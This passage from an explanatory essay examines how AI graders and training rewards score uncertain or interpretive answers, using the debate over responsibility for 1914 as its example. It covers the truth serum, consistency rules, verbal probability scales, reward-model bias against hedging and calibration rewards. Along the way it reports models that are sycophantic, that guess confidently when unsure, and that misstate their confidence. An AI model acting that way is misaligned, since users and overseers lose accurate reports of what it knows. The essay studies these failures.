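Later opinion isn't always better, because historians also respond to fashion, politics and the success of particular books. *The Sleepwalkers* revived the case for shared responsibility half a century after Fischer attacked it, so the best-scoring answer would depend on the year the panel was held. And if the historians have read everything and still disagree about standards, more discussion may not change how they split, and the grader would still be counting opinions, though better-informed ones.

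### Predictions that follow from a reading

Some readings imply different things about evidence that nobody has seen yet. Suppose an archive is about to open, and historians estimate a 30 per cent chance that it holds proof of a Russian decision for war before 23 July if McMeekin's reading is right, but only 5 per cent if it is wrong. An answer that gives his reading 10 per cent should then expect the proof with a probability of

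0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.075

An answer that gives his reading 60 per cent should assign a probability of 0.20 to finding the proof in the archive. The archive will show which forecast was better. If the proof is there, this forecast has a Brier penalty of 0.64, against 0.86 for the other. If it isn't, the penalties are 0.04 and 0.01. One result is weak evidence, but dozens of such predictions could separate a well-founded reading from a poor one. They would also show when an answer's reading implies no specific predictions.

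The grader has to be sure that the model hasn't already seen the evidence, because a model that has read about a document isn't predicting it. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about testing models on past events when nobody outside the company that trained them knows what was in the training data. Newly catalogued letters would make a fairer test than famous ones.

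This substitute comes closest to a real event, but it tests only the factual part of an interpretation. Two historians could make the same predictions about every archive in Europe and still disagree, as Hastings and McMeekin do, about what makes a government responsible.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Survey researchers have a similar problem, because they can't check whether people are honest about their opinions. In 2004 Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed a scoring method called the *Bayesian truth serum*. Each respondent gives her own answer and predicts what percentage of the others will give each answer. Her answer then earns

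information score = ln(actual share who gave the answer / geometric mean of the predicted shares)

The geometric mean averages the predictions by multiplying them instead of adding them. The score is positive when an answer is "surprisingly common", meaning more common than the group predicted. Suppose the ten historians' average predictions were 55 per cent for Germany, 30 for shared responsibility and 10 for joint responsibility. The actual shares are 50, 30 and 20 per cent, so the scores are −0.10, 0 and 0.69, and the least popular reading scores highest.

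A full version adds a score for the predictions:

prediction score = Σ (actual share) × ln(predicted share / actual share)

This is a logarithmic rule, so respondents do best by predicting honestly.

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) explains why rewarding answers that prove more common than predicted also encourages honesty. The explanation assumes that people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Suppose a historian who blames Germany for the war in 1914 expects 60 per cent of her colleagues to agree. She thinks those who disagree will give a lower figure, perhaps 40 per cent, so she expects the average prediction to be below 60 and her reading to prove more common than predicted. A historian with a rival reading reasons the same way about his. Each therefore expects an honest answer to score best, even if they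 think they are in the minority, whereas a rule that rewarded agreement with the majority would give them a reason to hide their view.

The proof assumes that respondents share a prior belief, update it on their own opinion by Bayes' rule, and expect everyone else to be honest. It also assumes a sample so large that no one person affects the totals. Weaver and Prelec doubt that real surveys meet these conditions. People with the same opinion make quite different predictions, and honesty is only one of the possible equilibria. The assumption of a shared prior would fit historians trained in different national traditions especially poorly.

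The method still worked in their experiments. In one, 133 people said which of 72 names and terms they recognised. The researchers had made up a third of the items. Participants who could win money through their truth-serum scores claimed to know fewer of the fake items than the control group, and about as many real ones. This held even for those who could also earn ten cents for each item they claimed to recognise.

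The truth serum can therefore help a grader get honest opinions from a panel, but a high score doesn't make a reading right. A related method is meant to identify the right answer, by selecting the option that is more common than the crowd predicted. If two of ten historians think Bethmann Hollweg expected Russia to fight, and the panel predicted only one would, the method selects their view over the majority's. That is reasonable if the two know something their colleagues don't. On a question of standards, it would only show which view was more common than the panel predicted. MIT's project page *Bayesian Truth Serum* lists applications to chess, medical diagnosis, political forecasting and artistic judgements, and the same doubt applies to the last of these.

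### Applying the truth serum to models

A language model can serve as its own crowd because its answers vary when it is asked the same question many times. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) used this variation to reduce *sycophancy*, the habit of agreeing with the user, in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*. They gave SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, true-or-false questions along with a user's opinion. The model produced 64 responses to each question, each with an answer and a prediction, and they used the truth-serum score as the training reward. When the user expressed a view, the share of answers that changed fell from 23 to 4 per cent and accuracy rose from 80 to 93 per cent, although the training never used the correct answers.

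The truth serum can be applied to models on questions with a short list of answers. But the result depends on treating 64 samples from one model as 64 respondents with private beliefs, and Mytsyk and colleagues say that it brings out the model's own belief, not the correct answer. The scoring also gives a group that reverses every answer the same score as an honest one. If a group agrees unanimously and predicts that it will, it scores zero, so the model has no incentive to change.

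Models repeat the same mistake across samples often enough to matter. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) audited nine errors by a DeepSeek model and found that, for four of them, three further samples all repeated the mistake. When asked about 1914, a model that has learned one tradition of scholarship could give the same answer in all 64 samples.

In another experiment, Mytsyk and colleagues found that a simpler scheme, which uses no predictions but also rewards rarer answers more, reduced sycophancy too. They conjecture that the extra reward for rarity is what reduces sycophancy. That reward may help a model resist a pushy user on a factual question, but on an interpretive one it could favour eccentric readings.

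Using several different models brings in more variety. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score an answer by how much it helps another model, the "expert", predict a third model's answer:

score = ln P(target's answer | source's answer) − ln P(target's answer)

They call the assumption of a common prior unrealistic, and prove that without it honesty is still approximately the best policy if the pool of models is large and varied enough. In their experiments, this reward restored most of the truthfulness that a model had lost through deliberately harmful training. However, models trained on the same texts will predict one another well whether or not those texts are right.

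### Consistency between stated probabilities

A grader can find some faults in a set of probabilities without any event or panel, because probabilities have to fit together. The consistency test in the Conceptual Reasoning Index, ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains), applies this to questions that only argument can address. Cooper and colleagues ask one instance of a model for the probability of a claim A, and another instance for the probability of A and B together. Since A and B can't both be true unless A is,

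P(A) ≥ P(A and B)

Suppose a model gives 50 per cent to "Germany was chiefly responsible" and 60 per cent to "Germany was chiefly responsible and its leaders wanted a European war". At least one figure must be wrong, and the grader can say so without taking a view on who was responsible for the war. People make this mistake too, because the added detail makes the story more convincing.

ACCoRD contains nearly 14,000 constraints of 18 types, which apply to probabilities or orders of preference. Models generated the constraints, and an automated process checked them. The index uses only the 567 that the researchers also approved by hand. A score of 100 means perfect consistency, and in August 2026 the best models still scored well below that.

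Paleka and colleagues used ten such rules to test forecasts. Three of them carry over easily to 1914.

| Rule | What it requires | Invented failure |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 50% that Germany was chiefly responsible, 60% that it was not |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 50% for A, 40% for B if A is true, but 35% for both |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given E) × P(E) + P(A given not E) × P(not E) | 50% for A now, 70% if a document turns up, 55% if it doesn't |

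The last failure is easy to miss in an essay. If a model's confidence will rise no matter what the archive contains, it should already be higher.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) had already tested similar rules. One was that paraphrases of a question should get the same probability. Another was that forecasts of a quantity that can move only one way, such as the number of people who have ever climbed Everest, should move only that way from one date to the next.

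Models often give probabilities that are inconsistent with each other. When Paleka and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 model, it broke the negation rule in more than half of cases by a margin at least as serious as giving two exclusive outcomes a total of 110 per cent. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities directly for yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. Jev's average violation of the negation rule was 0.064, compared with 0.122 for the open model Qwen3.8-27B when Qwen stated its probabilities in words. But the sum of Jev's probabilities for three exclusive options exceeded 1 by 0.14. A grader who asks about the three readings of 1914 in separate questions could therefore get a total of 114 per cent, and shouldn't treat any one of the figures as the model's considered view.

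Consistency is necessary if every question uses the same standard of responsibility. If one instance takes "responsible" to mean blame and another takes it to mean cause, their numbers may conflict without either being wrong. But consistency isn't sufficient. Giving the three readings 90, 5 and 5 per cent is coherent, and so is giving them 5, 5 and 90. As Paleka and colleagues note, a forecaster who answers 50 per cent to every question passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence rules.

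More consistent models tended to forecast better, though this depended on the rule. On questions from forecasting sites, violations of the conditional rule had a correlation of 0.92 with Brier scores. On questions generated from news articles, the correlation was 0.71 for the conditional rule and −0.36 for the negation rule. Some of this reflects stronger models being better at both consistency and forecasting. Adjusting one model's forecasts to remove inconsistencies made them more consistent on the targeted rules, but did not reliably make them more accurate or more consistent on other rules. A grader can use consistency to reject a set of probabilities, but a model trained on it may learn to be consistent without becoming more accurate.

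### Uncertainty stated in words

Most answers about history state uncertainty with words like "probable" or "suggests" rather than percentages, so a grader has to decide how much confidence those words express.

Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's Office of National Estimates, gave the classic example of people agreeing on a phrase but meaning different probabilities by it in a 1964 essay, *Words of Estimative Probability*. In 1951, American analysts had called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent meant a chance of about 65%, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, their estimates ranged from 20% to 80%. He proposed fixed meanings for such phrases, and the US Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) later set its own.

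| Kent's term | Kent's range | Nearest terms in ICD 203 | Range in ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Probable | 63–87% | Likely, or probable | 55–80% |
| Chances about even | 40–60% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Probably not | 20–40% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Almost certainly not | 2–12% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

The two scales don't match, so a grader should tell the model which one to use before it answers. If she can't, she should treat the phrase as a range and score both ends. Suppose the model answers that it is "probable" that Germany was chiefly responsible, and half of the invented panel agrees that Germany was. The expected yes-or-no Brier penalty is 0.25 if "probable" means 55 per cent and 0.34 if it means 80 per cent. An answer of "65 per cent" gets 0.27, which is within that range, so the grader has no basis for ranking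 either answer above the other.

Phrases such as "arguably" and "may have" are compatible with almost any probability, so entering them as 50 per cent would credit the writer with a judgement she never made. The grader should not score them as probabilities, but should penalise them under the rubric's criterion for commitment.

ICD 203 distinguishes confidence from likelihood, and a grader who converts "high confidence" into 90 per cent confuses the two. An analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. One answer might give Germany 50 per cent after weighing all the evidence, and another might give the same figure after reading one book. Every scoring rule gives both answers the same score, because it uses only the number. The grader has to judge the basis for each estimate from the reasons given, and ask what new evidence would change the estimate.

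Asking the model for a percentage avoids having to translate its words into numbers, but the percentage can vary with the wording of the prompt. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* reports that when models rated the same fixed answers again with equivalent prompts, between 4 and 9 per cent of the answers crossed a confidence threshold of 0.8 just because the wording had changed. A grader should therefore ask in several ways and report both the average and the spread of the numbers.

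## How training can favour one confident account

Answer B's probabilities and caveats earn credit only if somebody scores them. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the reward model usually learns from people who only pick the better of two answers. If these people dislike phrases such as "I'm not sure", they could choose A even though B has the better argument. The reward model could then score A higher, and the training that follows could favour answers like A. Researchers have tested each of these steps separately, mostly with questions of fact.

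### What people choose

Preference datasets record which of two texts a rater chose. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four of them for phrases of doubt, such as "I'm not sure", and phrases of certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain". Phrases of doubt appeared in 5.02 per cent of the rejected texts and 4.47 per cent of the chosen ones. Phrases of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95 per cent against 2.72. The raters were therefore biased against doubt but did not favour emphatic certainty, and plain statements with neither kind of phrase did best.

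These differences are small, and the wording may not have caused them. Answers containing "I'm not sure" are often worse, so raters may have rejected them for their content.

Plain statements do sound confident, though. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people trivia questions with the opening words of an AI system's reply, and asked whether they would rely on it or look up the answer. People relied on plain openings such as "It's" nearly 90 per cent of the time, about as often as on openings that expressed certainty. When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90 per cent of the time. So the plain statement "Germany was chiefly responsible", with no doubts expressed, is enough to make Answer A sound confident.

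People who have an answer key seem to ignore expressions of certainty or doubt. In an experiment in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), nine people marked factual answers against a reference. Three saw plain answers, three saw the same answers with phrases of certainty added, and three saw them with phrases of doubt added. The groups' accuracy was 87.3, 87.3 and 87.0 per cent respectively.

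Raters of essays on 1914 have no answer key. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that when there are several legitimate ways to evaluate a response, raters judge it by whichever quality stands out. A confident tone is obvious at once, while judging how well an essay weighs three interpretations takes time and knowledge. This makes a bias towards essay A plausible, but no one in these experiments had to choose between essays like A and B.

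### What reward models learn

Zhou and colleagues also tested an open reward model from OpenAssistant, trained on the datasets they had searched. They gave it questions about capital cities, with replies that contained only an opening phrase such as "I think it's". On average, the model gave plain openings a score of 4.03, compared with 0.82 for phrases of certainty and −1.86 for phrases of doubt, the same order as in the human choices.

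Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, changing only the confidence stated in a response. They took pairs of responses in which one was labelled better, and added a line with a random confidence score, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low. The table shows how often two models gave the higher reward to the option named first. ArmoRM is a reward model. Tulu 2 DPO is a chat model trained directly on preferences, but it can also score responses.

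| Comparison | ArmoRM | Tulu 2 DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Better response over worse, no confidence stated | 92% | 75% |
| Better response: high confidence over low | 97% | 60% |
| Worse response: high confidence over low | 87% | 59% |
| Better response with low confidence over worse response with high | 41% | 64% |

Both models usually rewarded high confidence in the worse response as well as in the better one, where rewarding it is reasonable. With ArmoRM, a single added line made the worse response win most of the time. Tulu 2 DPO was much less sensitive, so the strength of the bias depends on the model.

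The bias persists in newer reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) retested the OpenAssistant model and tested four newer ones, including the top model in a widely used ranking. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of some answers. All five models scored a wrong answer higher without this hedge than with it. When the hedge came before the correct answer, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. These questions had checkable answers, and Fein and colleagues acknowledge that their study mostly leaves out open-ended tasks.

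### From the reward to the trained model

A biased reward model matters only if training passes its bias on. Leng and colleagues compared models before and after preference training by asking them common-sense questions and having them rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings were spread over the scale before training and clustered near the top afterwards. Zhou and colleagues had found a similar change in the older GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. The base models used more phrases of doubt than of certainty, while the versions trained with RLHF did the reverse.

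A newer experiment found no such effect from ordinary training. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with one of the reward models that had penalised hedging in the tests by Fein and colleagues. Its stated confidence stayed where it had started. Confidence rose only when they also penalised long responses:

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

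A token is a word or part of a word, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ at 4 or 8, the responses became shorter, as intended. But the model also became more confident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions, while its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed about the same.

A reward model's bias against hedging therefore doesn't always make the trained model more confident. But the experiment started with an "Instruct" model, which had already been through post-training, and that earlier training may have raised its confidence.

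The length penalty matters for interpretive questions because weighing rival readings takes space. If B uses 200 more tokens than A to discuss the rival readings and λ is 4, B loses 8 points, however good its argument is. A developer who adds the penalty to stop padding may also discourage the model from weighing the evidence.

### How AI judges react to hedging

Developers can also use an AI judge to supply the reward. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* presents EMBER, a benchmark that tests whether phrases of doubt or certainty change a judge's verdict when the content stays the same. Its main part has 2,000 answers to factual questions, each written in three versions: plain, with a phrase of certainty, and with a phrase of doubt. The judge also sees a reference answer, so it could ignore the added phrase. The table shows the percentage of 844 correct answers by GPT-4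 that each judge accepted.

| Judge | Plain | Phrase of certainty | Phrase of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0 | 90.1 | 47.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8 | 94.4 | 91.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6 | 77.9 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5 | 86.5 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 91.2 | 73.7 |

Four of the five judges also marked down overstated certainty, though usually by less than they marked down doubt. Like the human raters in the preference data, they favoured plain statements. GPT-4 Turbo was the exception, accepting slightly more of these answers when they expressed doubt.

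The exception disappeared when the judges had to choose between a correct and an incorrect response to an instruction. GPT-4 Turbo chose correctly 92.9 per cent of the time when both responses were plainly worded. This fell to 89.8 per cent when the correct one was worded too confidently and to 86.3 per cent when it was worded with doubt.

The effect can be large enough to reverse a comparison between models. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o's responses beat GPT-3.5 Turbo's 58.6 per cent of the time. That fell to 22.8 per cent after the researchers added phrases of doubt to GPT-4o's responses alone.

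These judges all date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are best read as a record of older models. Larger judges tended to be less sensitive to the added phrases, and current judges may be even less sensitive. The 2026 tests by Fein and colleagues don't show whether they are, because they cover trained reward models rather than chat models prompted to act as judges.

### From factual questions to interpretive ones

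The tests of capital cities, multiple-choice questions and EMBER's factual answers all use questions with a known answer, so a grader with a key can ignore "I'm not sure" and mark the rest. In Answer B, the doubt is part of the answer, because removing "50 per cent" would change what B claims about the evidence. A reward model that penalises doubt would therefore penalise B's content as well as its style.

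The bias could therefore do more harm on interpretive questions, but nobody can infer its size there from tests on trivia. The preference data that Zhou and colleagues searched also included summaries and general conversations, which suggests that people's dislike of doubt isn't limited to factual questions. But a historian may see a careful qualification as a sign of expertise and reward it. Developers should test for this risk, though the evidence doesn't show that current training makes history essays too confident.

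### When a reward for matching favours one reading

A grader who ignores tone can still encourage overconfidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) considers tests that give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. A model that always guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty. When the researchers asked a DeepSeek model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

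*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. Developers can discourage guessing by deducting points for wrong answers, as *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) does, but that requires knowing which answers are wrong.

On the 1914 question, a similar incentive arises if an answer earns 1 when its preferred reading matches that of a randomly chosen historian, and 0 otherwise. If the model gives reading r with probability q(r), and a share p(r) of the panel holds it, then

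expected reward = Σ q(r) × p(r)

The table uses the invented panel's split of 50, 30 and 20 per cent.

| What the model does | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Always says Germany | 0.50 |
| Varies in proportion to the panel | 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38 |
| Gives each reading equally often | 0.33 |

The model is less likely to match when it gives any reading other than Germany, so no mixture of readings can beat always saying Germany. This holds even when the most common reading has the support of less than half the panel. With a split of four, three and three, always giving the most common reading scores 0.40, while giving each reading in proportion to its support scores 0.34, even though six in ten historians reject the most common reading. An AI judge that always sides with the largest group would strengthen the incentive further, because the most common reading would then score 1 every time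 and the others 0.

In practice, developers often limit how far training can move a model from its starting point. Lamparth and colleagues give the standard formula for the best policy under such a limit:

new probability ∝ starting probability × e^(reward / β)

A larger β keeps the model closer to where it started. The symbol ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the model starts by giving the three readings 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the time, and its reward for each is the chance of a match. With β at 1, the shares become 56, 27 and 17 per cent. With β at 0.1, they become 91, 7 and 2 per cent. The same reward can therefore shift the shares slightly or make one reading dominate, depending on how tightly the developer limits the change.

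This calculation explains why a model might keep giving the same reading, but not why it would sound certain. A model that says "Germany, with 50 per cent confidence" every time also scores 0.50. The model also gains nothing by discussing the alternatives, which is true of any score for matching a single reading.

### Narrower topics after training

Some evidence on narrowing comes from policy questions with several defensible answers. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, compared models from eight open families before and after post-training, the stage that turns a base model into one that follows instructions. They asked each model, in 64 wordings, for the best or most promising solution to the climate crisis, took 50 replies per wording, and sorted the solutions into 48 topics.

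Mentions of renewable energy became much more common after post-training, while mentions of alternative economic systems and social or political approaches became rarer. For the larger post-trained models, the odds of mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times those for the base models. This is a ratio of odds, not probabilities, so if a base model mentioned renewable energy in 10 per cent of its replies, the post-trained model would mention it in about 83 per cent.

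A second test, on poverty and homelessness, gave similar results. Replies suggested retraining workers or a universal basic income more often, and reforms of landlordship or pensions less often. The diversity score for key terms fell from 0.71 to 0.59.

The four newer commercial models that Peter and colleagues tested, including GPT-5 Nano and a version of Claude Haiku, showed broadly the same pattern on climate. But they mentioned nuclear power much more often than the open post-trained models did, so the same topics don't always disappear. The researchers chose cheaper models because sampling so many replies from the most capable ones would have cost too much.

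Post-training includes several kinds of training, so this comparison can't show that rewards caused the narrowing. The prompts also asked for one-sentence answers, which leave little room for more than one solution. A model that always names renewable energy in one sentence might still discuss political change in a full essay. Some narrowing may be an improvement, since base models also produce irrelevant or harmful text.

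Yang and colleagues found another kind of narrowness in their creative-writing experiments. The models reached typical human responses more easily than unusual ones, and they fell furthest behind a fresh sample of people on the unusual ones. Adding more models helped less and less, and all five together still covered less than the human sample did. The experiments didn't compare models before and after training, so they can't show where the narrowness came from. But the results are a reason to check whether a minority reading such as McMeekin's survives when a developer combines answers from several models.

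### Discussing both sides and choosing one

The strongest contrary evidence comes from medicine. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, wrote 50 clinical dilemmas with two medically reasonable options each. In one, a doctor must decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will, which may prevent harm but overrides the patient's autonomy. The researchers put every case to 12 models ten times and to 25 American physicians once.

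The models' explanations covered the values on both sides well. For each option, the researchers calculated what share of its supporting values the explanation mentioned, then averaged the two shares. The mean score was 0.86 out of 1. A second score, based on how much of the explanation discussed each value, averaged 0.61. This may mean the models wrote more about the side they chose.

These explanations are closer to B than to A. Even so, a typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten on 82 per cent of the cases. The physicians were far more divided, and in 24 of the 50 cases no more than 70 per cent of them chose the same option. The models were no less consistent on the cases that split the physicians.

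Consistency isn't a fault in itself. Each physician answered only once, and might have given the same recommendation every time if asked ten times. The models differed in the values they favoured about as much as the physicians did, so training hasn't given them all the same priorities, but a patient who uses one model gets that model's priorities every time.

There are two reasons to be cautious about applying the 0.86 to an open question like the one about 1914. First, the models saw both options in the prompt, along with the patient's or family's wishes, while someone who asks who was responsible for the war may not mention any of the readings. Second, the 0.86, like other coverage scores, measures whether an explanation mentions a value, not whether it weighs that value fairly or how confident it sounds.

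### Evidence of too much hedging

Training could also make models hedge too much. *BiasReducer* (2026) tests reward models for biases including hedging, which it defines as a preference related to cautious language regardless of the answer's quality. This definition covers rewarding caution too much as well as too little.

The available figures show more missing hedges than needless ones in models' answers. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3 per cent of models' wrong answers contained no hedge, while 11.1 per cent of their correct answers contained one. Some of the hedges on correct answers may have been needless, but others may have reflected real doubt. Hedging was a poor guide to accuracy, since 64.0 per cent of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2 per cent of unhedged ones.

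Needless hedging can mislead people, although they may recover from it more easily than from false confidence. In a longer version of their trivia game, Zhou and colleagues had an AI system express doubt about five correct answers during the first 20 rounds. Players averaged 66 per cent in the rounds with misleading wording, then 98 per cent once the system's wording matched its accuracy. When the system instead sounded certain about five wrong answers, players averaged 76 per cent in the misleading rounds but only 86 per cent afterwards.

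Graders can't distinguish B from C by counting hedges, because both express doubt and only B gives reasons for it. It is more useful to check whether an answer states the assumption its conclusion depends on. *Wrong with Confidence* included questions that left out a detail needed to answer them. Models attempted 471 answers to these questions, and only 27 of those answers stated an assumption or pointed out that something was missing. These were factual questions, but a model does something similar when it answers the question about 1914 without defining "responsible".

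## Rewards that credit more than one reading

A model rewarded only for matching a reading scores best by always naming the most common one, and it gains nothing by expressing uncertainty. Researchers first tried to fix this with a reward that also scores the model's confidence.

### Scoring the answer and the confidence together

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their method RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons about a question, then gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

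reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and the squared term is the Brier penalty. A correct answer given with 90 per cent confidence earns 0.99. A wrong one costs the model 0.81 at 90 per cent confidence but only 0.01 at 10 per cent.

A model might seem able to avoid the penalty by giving a hopeless answer with no confidence. But if an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected reward is

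p² − (q − p)²

The model does best by setting q equal to p. Its average reward is then p², so the answer most likely to be correct still earns the most. Damani and colleagues prove a similar result for other scoring rules with a bounded penalty. The result can fail for the logarithmic rule, whose penalty has no bound. If that rule replaced the Brier penalty, an answer with an even chance of being right would earn at best −0.19 on average (0.5 − 0.69), while an answer certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, would earn 0.

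In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026) used a reward based on the logarithmic rule for factual questions, and it improved calibration even on tasks outside the training. A developer who uses this rule should still check that accuracy hasn't fallen.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have good reason to doubt its answers. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence.

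| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. Most of the gain came from the reward. When the researchers told the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. On unfamiliar datasets, though, the RLCR model's error was still large, at 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

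To apply RLCR to the question about 1914, a developer has to decide what counts as correct. Suppose c is 1 when the answer matches the reading of a historian drawn at random from the invented panel. The best expected reward is then 0.25 for Germany, 0.09 for shared responsibility and 0.04 for joint responsibility. The model would still name Germany every time, but now with a stated confidence of 50 per cent. That is more honest than Answer A, but the user still doesn't learn what the other readings are.

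### Several answers in one response

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extend RLCR to a list of answers. The model gives K different answers, each with its own confidence, and the reward is

reward = Σ vᵢ − (1/K) × Σ (qᵢ − vᵢ)²

where vᵢ is 1 if answer i is on the list of valid answers and 0 otherwise, and qᵢ is the confidence in that answer. If the model repeats an answer, it gets no reward at all.

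One of their examples is a 61-year-old man with a fever and sharp chest pain who is coughing up blood. The dataset lists nine plausible diagnoses. The trained model suggested pulmonary embolism (a blocked artery in the lung) with a confidence of 0.45, pneumonia with 0.35 and tuberculosis with 0.20. Only pneumonia and tuberculosis are on the list, so

reward = 2 − (0.45² + 0.65² + 0.80²) / 3 = 2 − 0.42 = 1.58

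A doctor might well consider a pulmonary embolism in such a patient, but the model gets no credit for an answer that isn't on the list.

The formula treats each confidence as the probability that an answer is on the list. Several answers can be on the list, so the confidences don't have to add up to 1, as they do in this example and would if only one diagnosis could be right. For 1914, all three readings are in the reference set, so an answer that gave each reading 100 per cent would earn the full 3. Answer B's 50, 30 and 20 per cent would earn 2.54, and Answer C would earn 2.56 if the grader converted "equally good" into a third for each reading. The reward trains the model to estimate how likely each reading is to be defensible rather than how strongly the evidence supports it.

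Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers and compared it with a model trained to give one, which they sampled three times. They also prompted the single-answer model for three answers. The table shows the results without the confidence term. The questions with missing evidence come from HotpotQA. Each has one correct answer but lacks one or both of the paragraphs needed to find it.

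| Model | Medical: coverage measure | Medical: top answer correct | Missing evidence: coverage measure | Missing evidence: top answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for one answer, sampled three times | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Trained for one answer, prompted for three | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Trained for three answers | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.19 |

On the medical cases, the coverage measure rose from 0.62 to 0.79, while the accuracy of the top answer fell from 0.50 to 0.42. Prompting the single-answer model for three diagnoses lowered its accuracy by the same amount, so the loss may come from asking for several answers rather than from the new reward. On the questions with missing evidence, the model found the correct answer more often, and its top answer was as accurate as before. Programming showed no trade-off either, and the top answer's accuracy rose from 0.29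 to 0.49.

The size of the medical gain is hard to interpret because the paper's formula defines coverage as the share of the three answers that are valid, while its results table calls it the average number of correct answers. If 0.79 is a share, the second and third diagnoses must have been valid about 97 per cent of the time, although the model is supposed to put its best answer first. If it is an average count, fewer than one diagnosis in three was valid. Coverage usually means the share of the dataset's list that the model found, which neither definition measures.

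The confidence term worked well on the medical cases, where the calibration error for the top answer was 0.01. When evidence was missing, the error was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for a model trained by RLCR to give one answer. The researchers found that the model's three confidences tended to add up to 1, even though the correct answer was among the three less than 30 per cent of the time. A model that does this might offer three accounts of what Bethmann Hollweg expected Russia to do and assign no probability to all three being wrong.

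A rule against repeated answers doesn't guarantee that the answers differ in substance. In the programming test, two programs counted as different if their code had a different structure. In one of the paper's examples of diversity, two of the three programs use the same method to compare the lengths of two numbers and differ only in which intermediate results they store. A model could satisfy a similar rule for 1914 by stating Fischer's reading twice in different words.

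### Recall for ambiguous requests, precision for clear ones

Asking for exactly three answers makes little sense when a question has only one. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, let the model choose how many to give, up to five, and pair each answer with the interpretation it assumes. The reward depends on how many valid answers the training data list:

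if several answers are valid, reward = matched answers / valid answers (recall)

if one answer is valid, reward = matched answers / answers given (precision)

The scorer matches each of the model's answers to at most one valid answer and can give partial credit for a close match. In one example, a passage describes the states that ruled Silesia, and the user asks about Bohemia and then "What other state ruled it?" Depending on the period, the answer could be Greater Moravia, the early Polish state or the Holy Roman Empire. A model that gives two of these earns 2/3. If it answers a clear question correctly but adds two unnecessary alternatives, it earns 1/3.

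Only the penalty on clear questions discourages the model from inventing ambiguity, because the reward does not penalize spurious interpretations of ambiguous questions. The balance between the two kinds of question in training therefore matters a great deal. The original data contained far more clear questions, so Saparina and Lapata repeated the ambiguous ones until there were three for every clear one.

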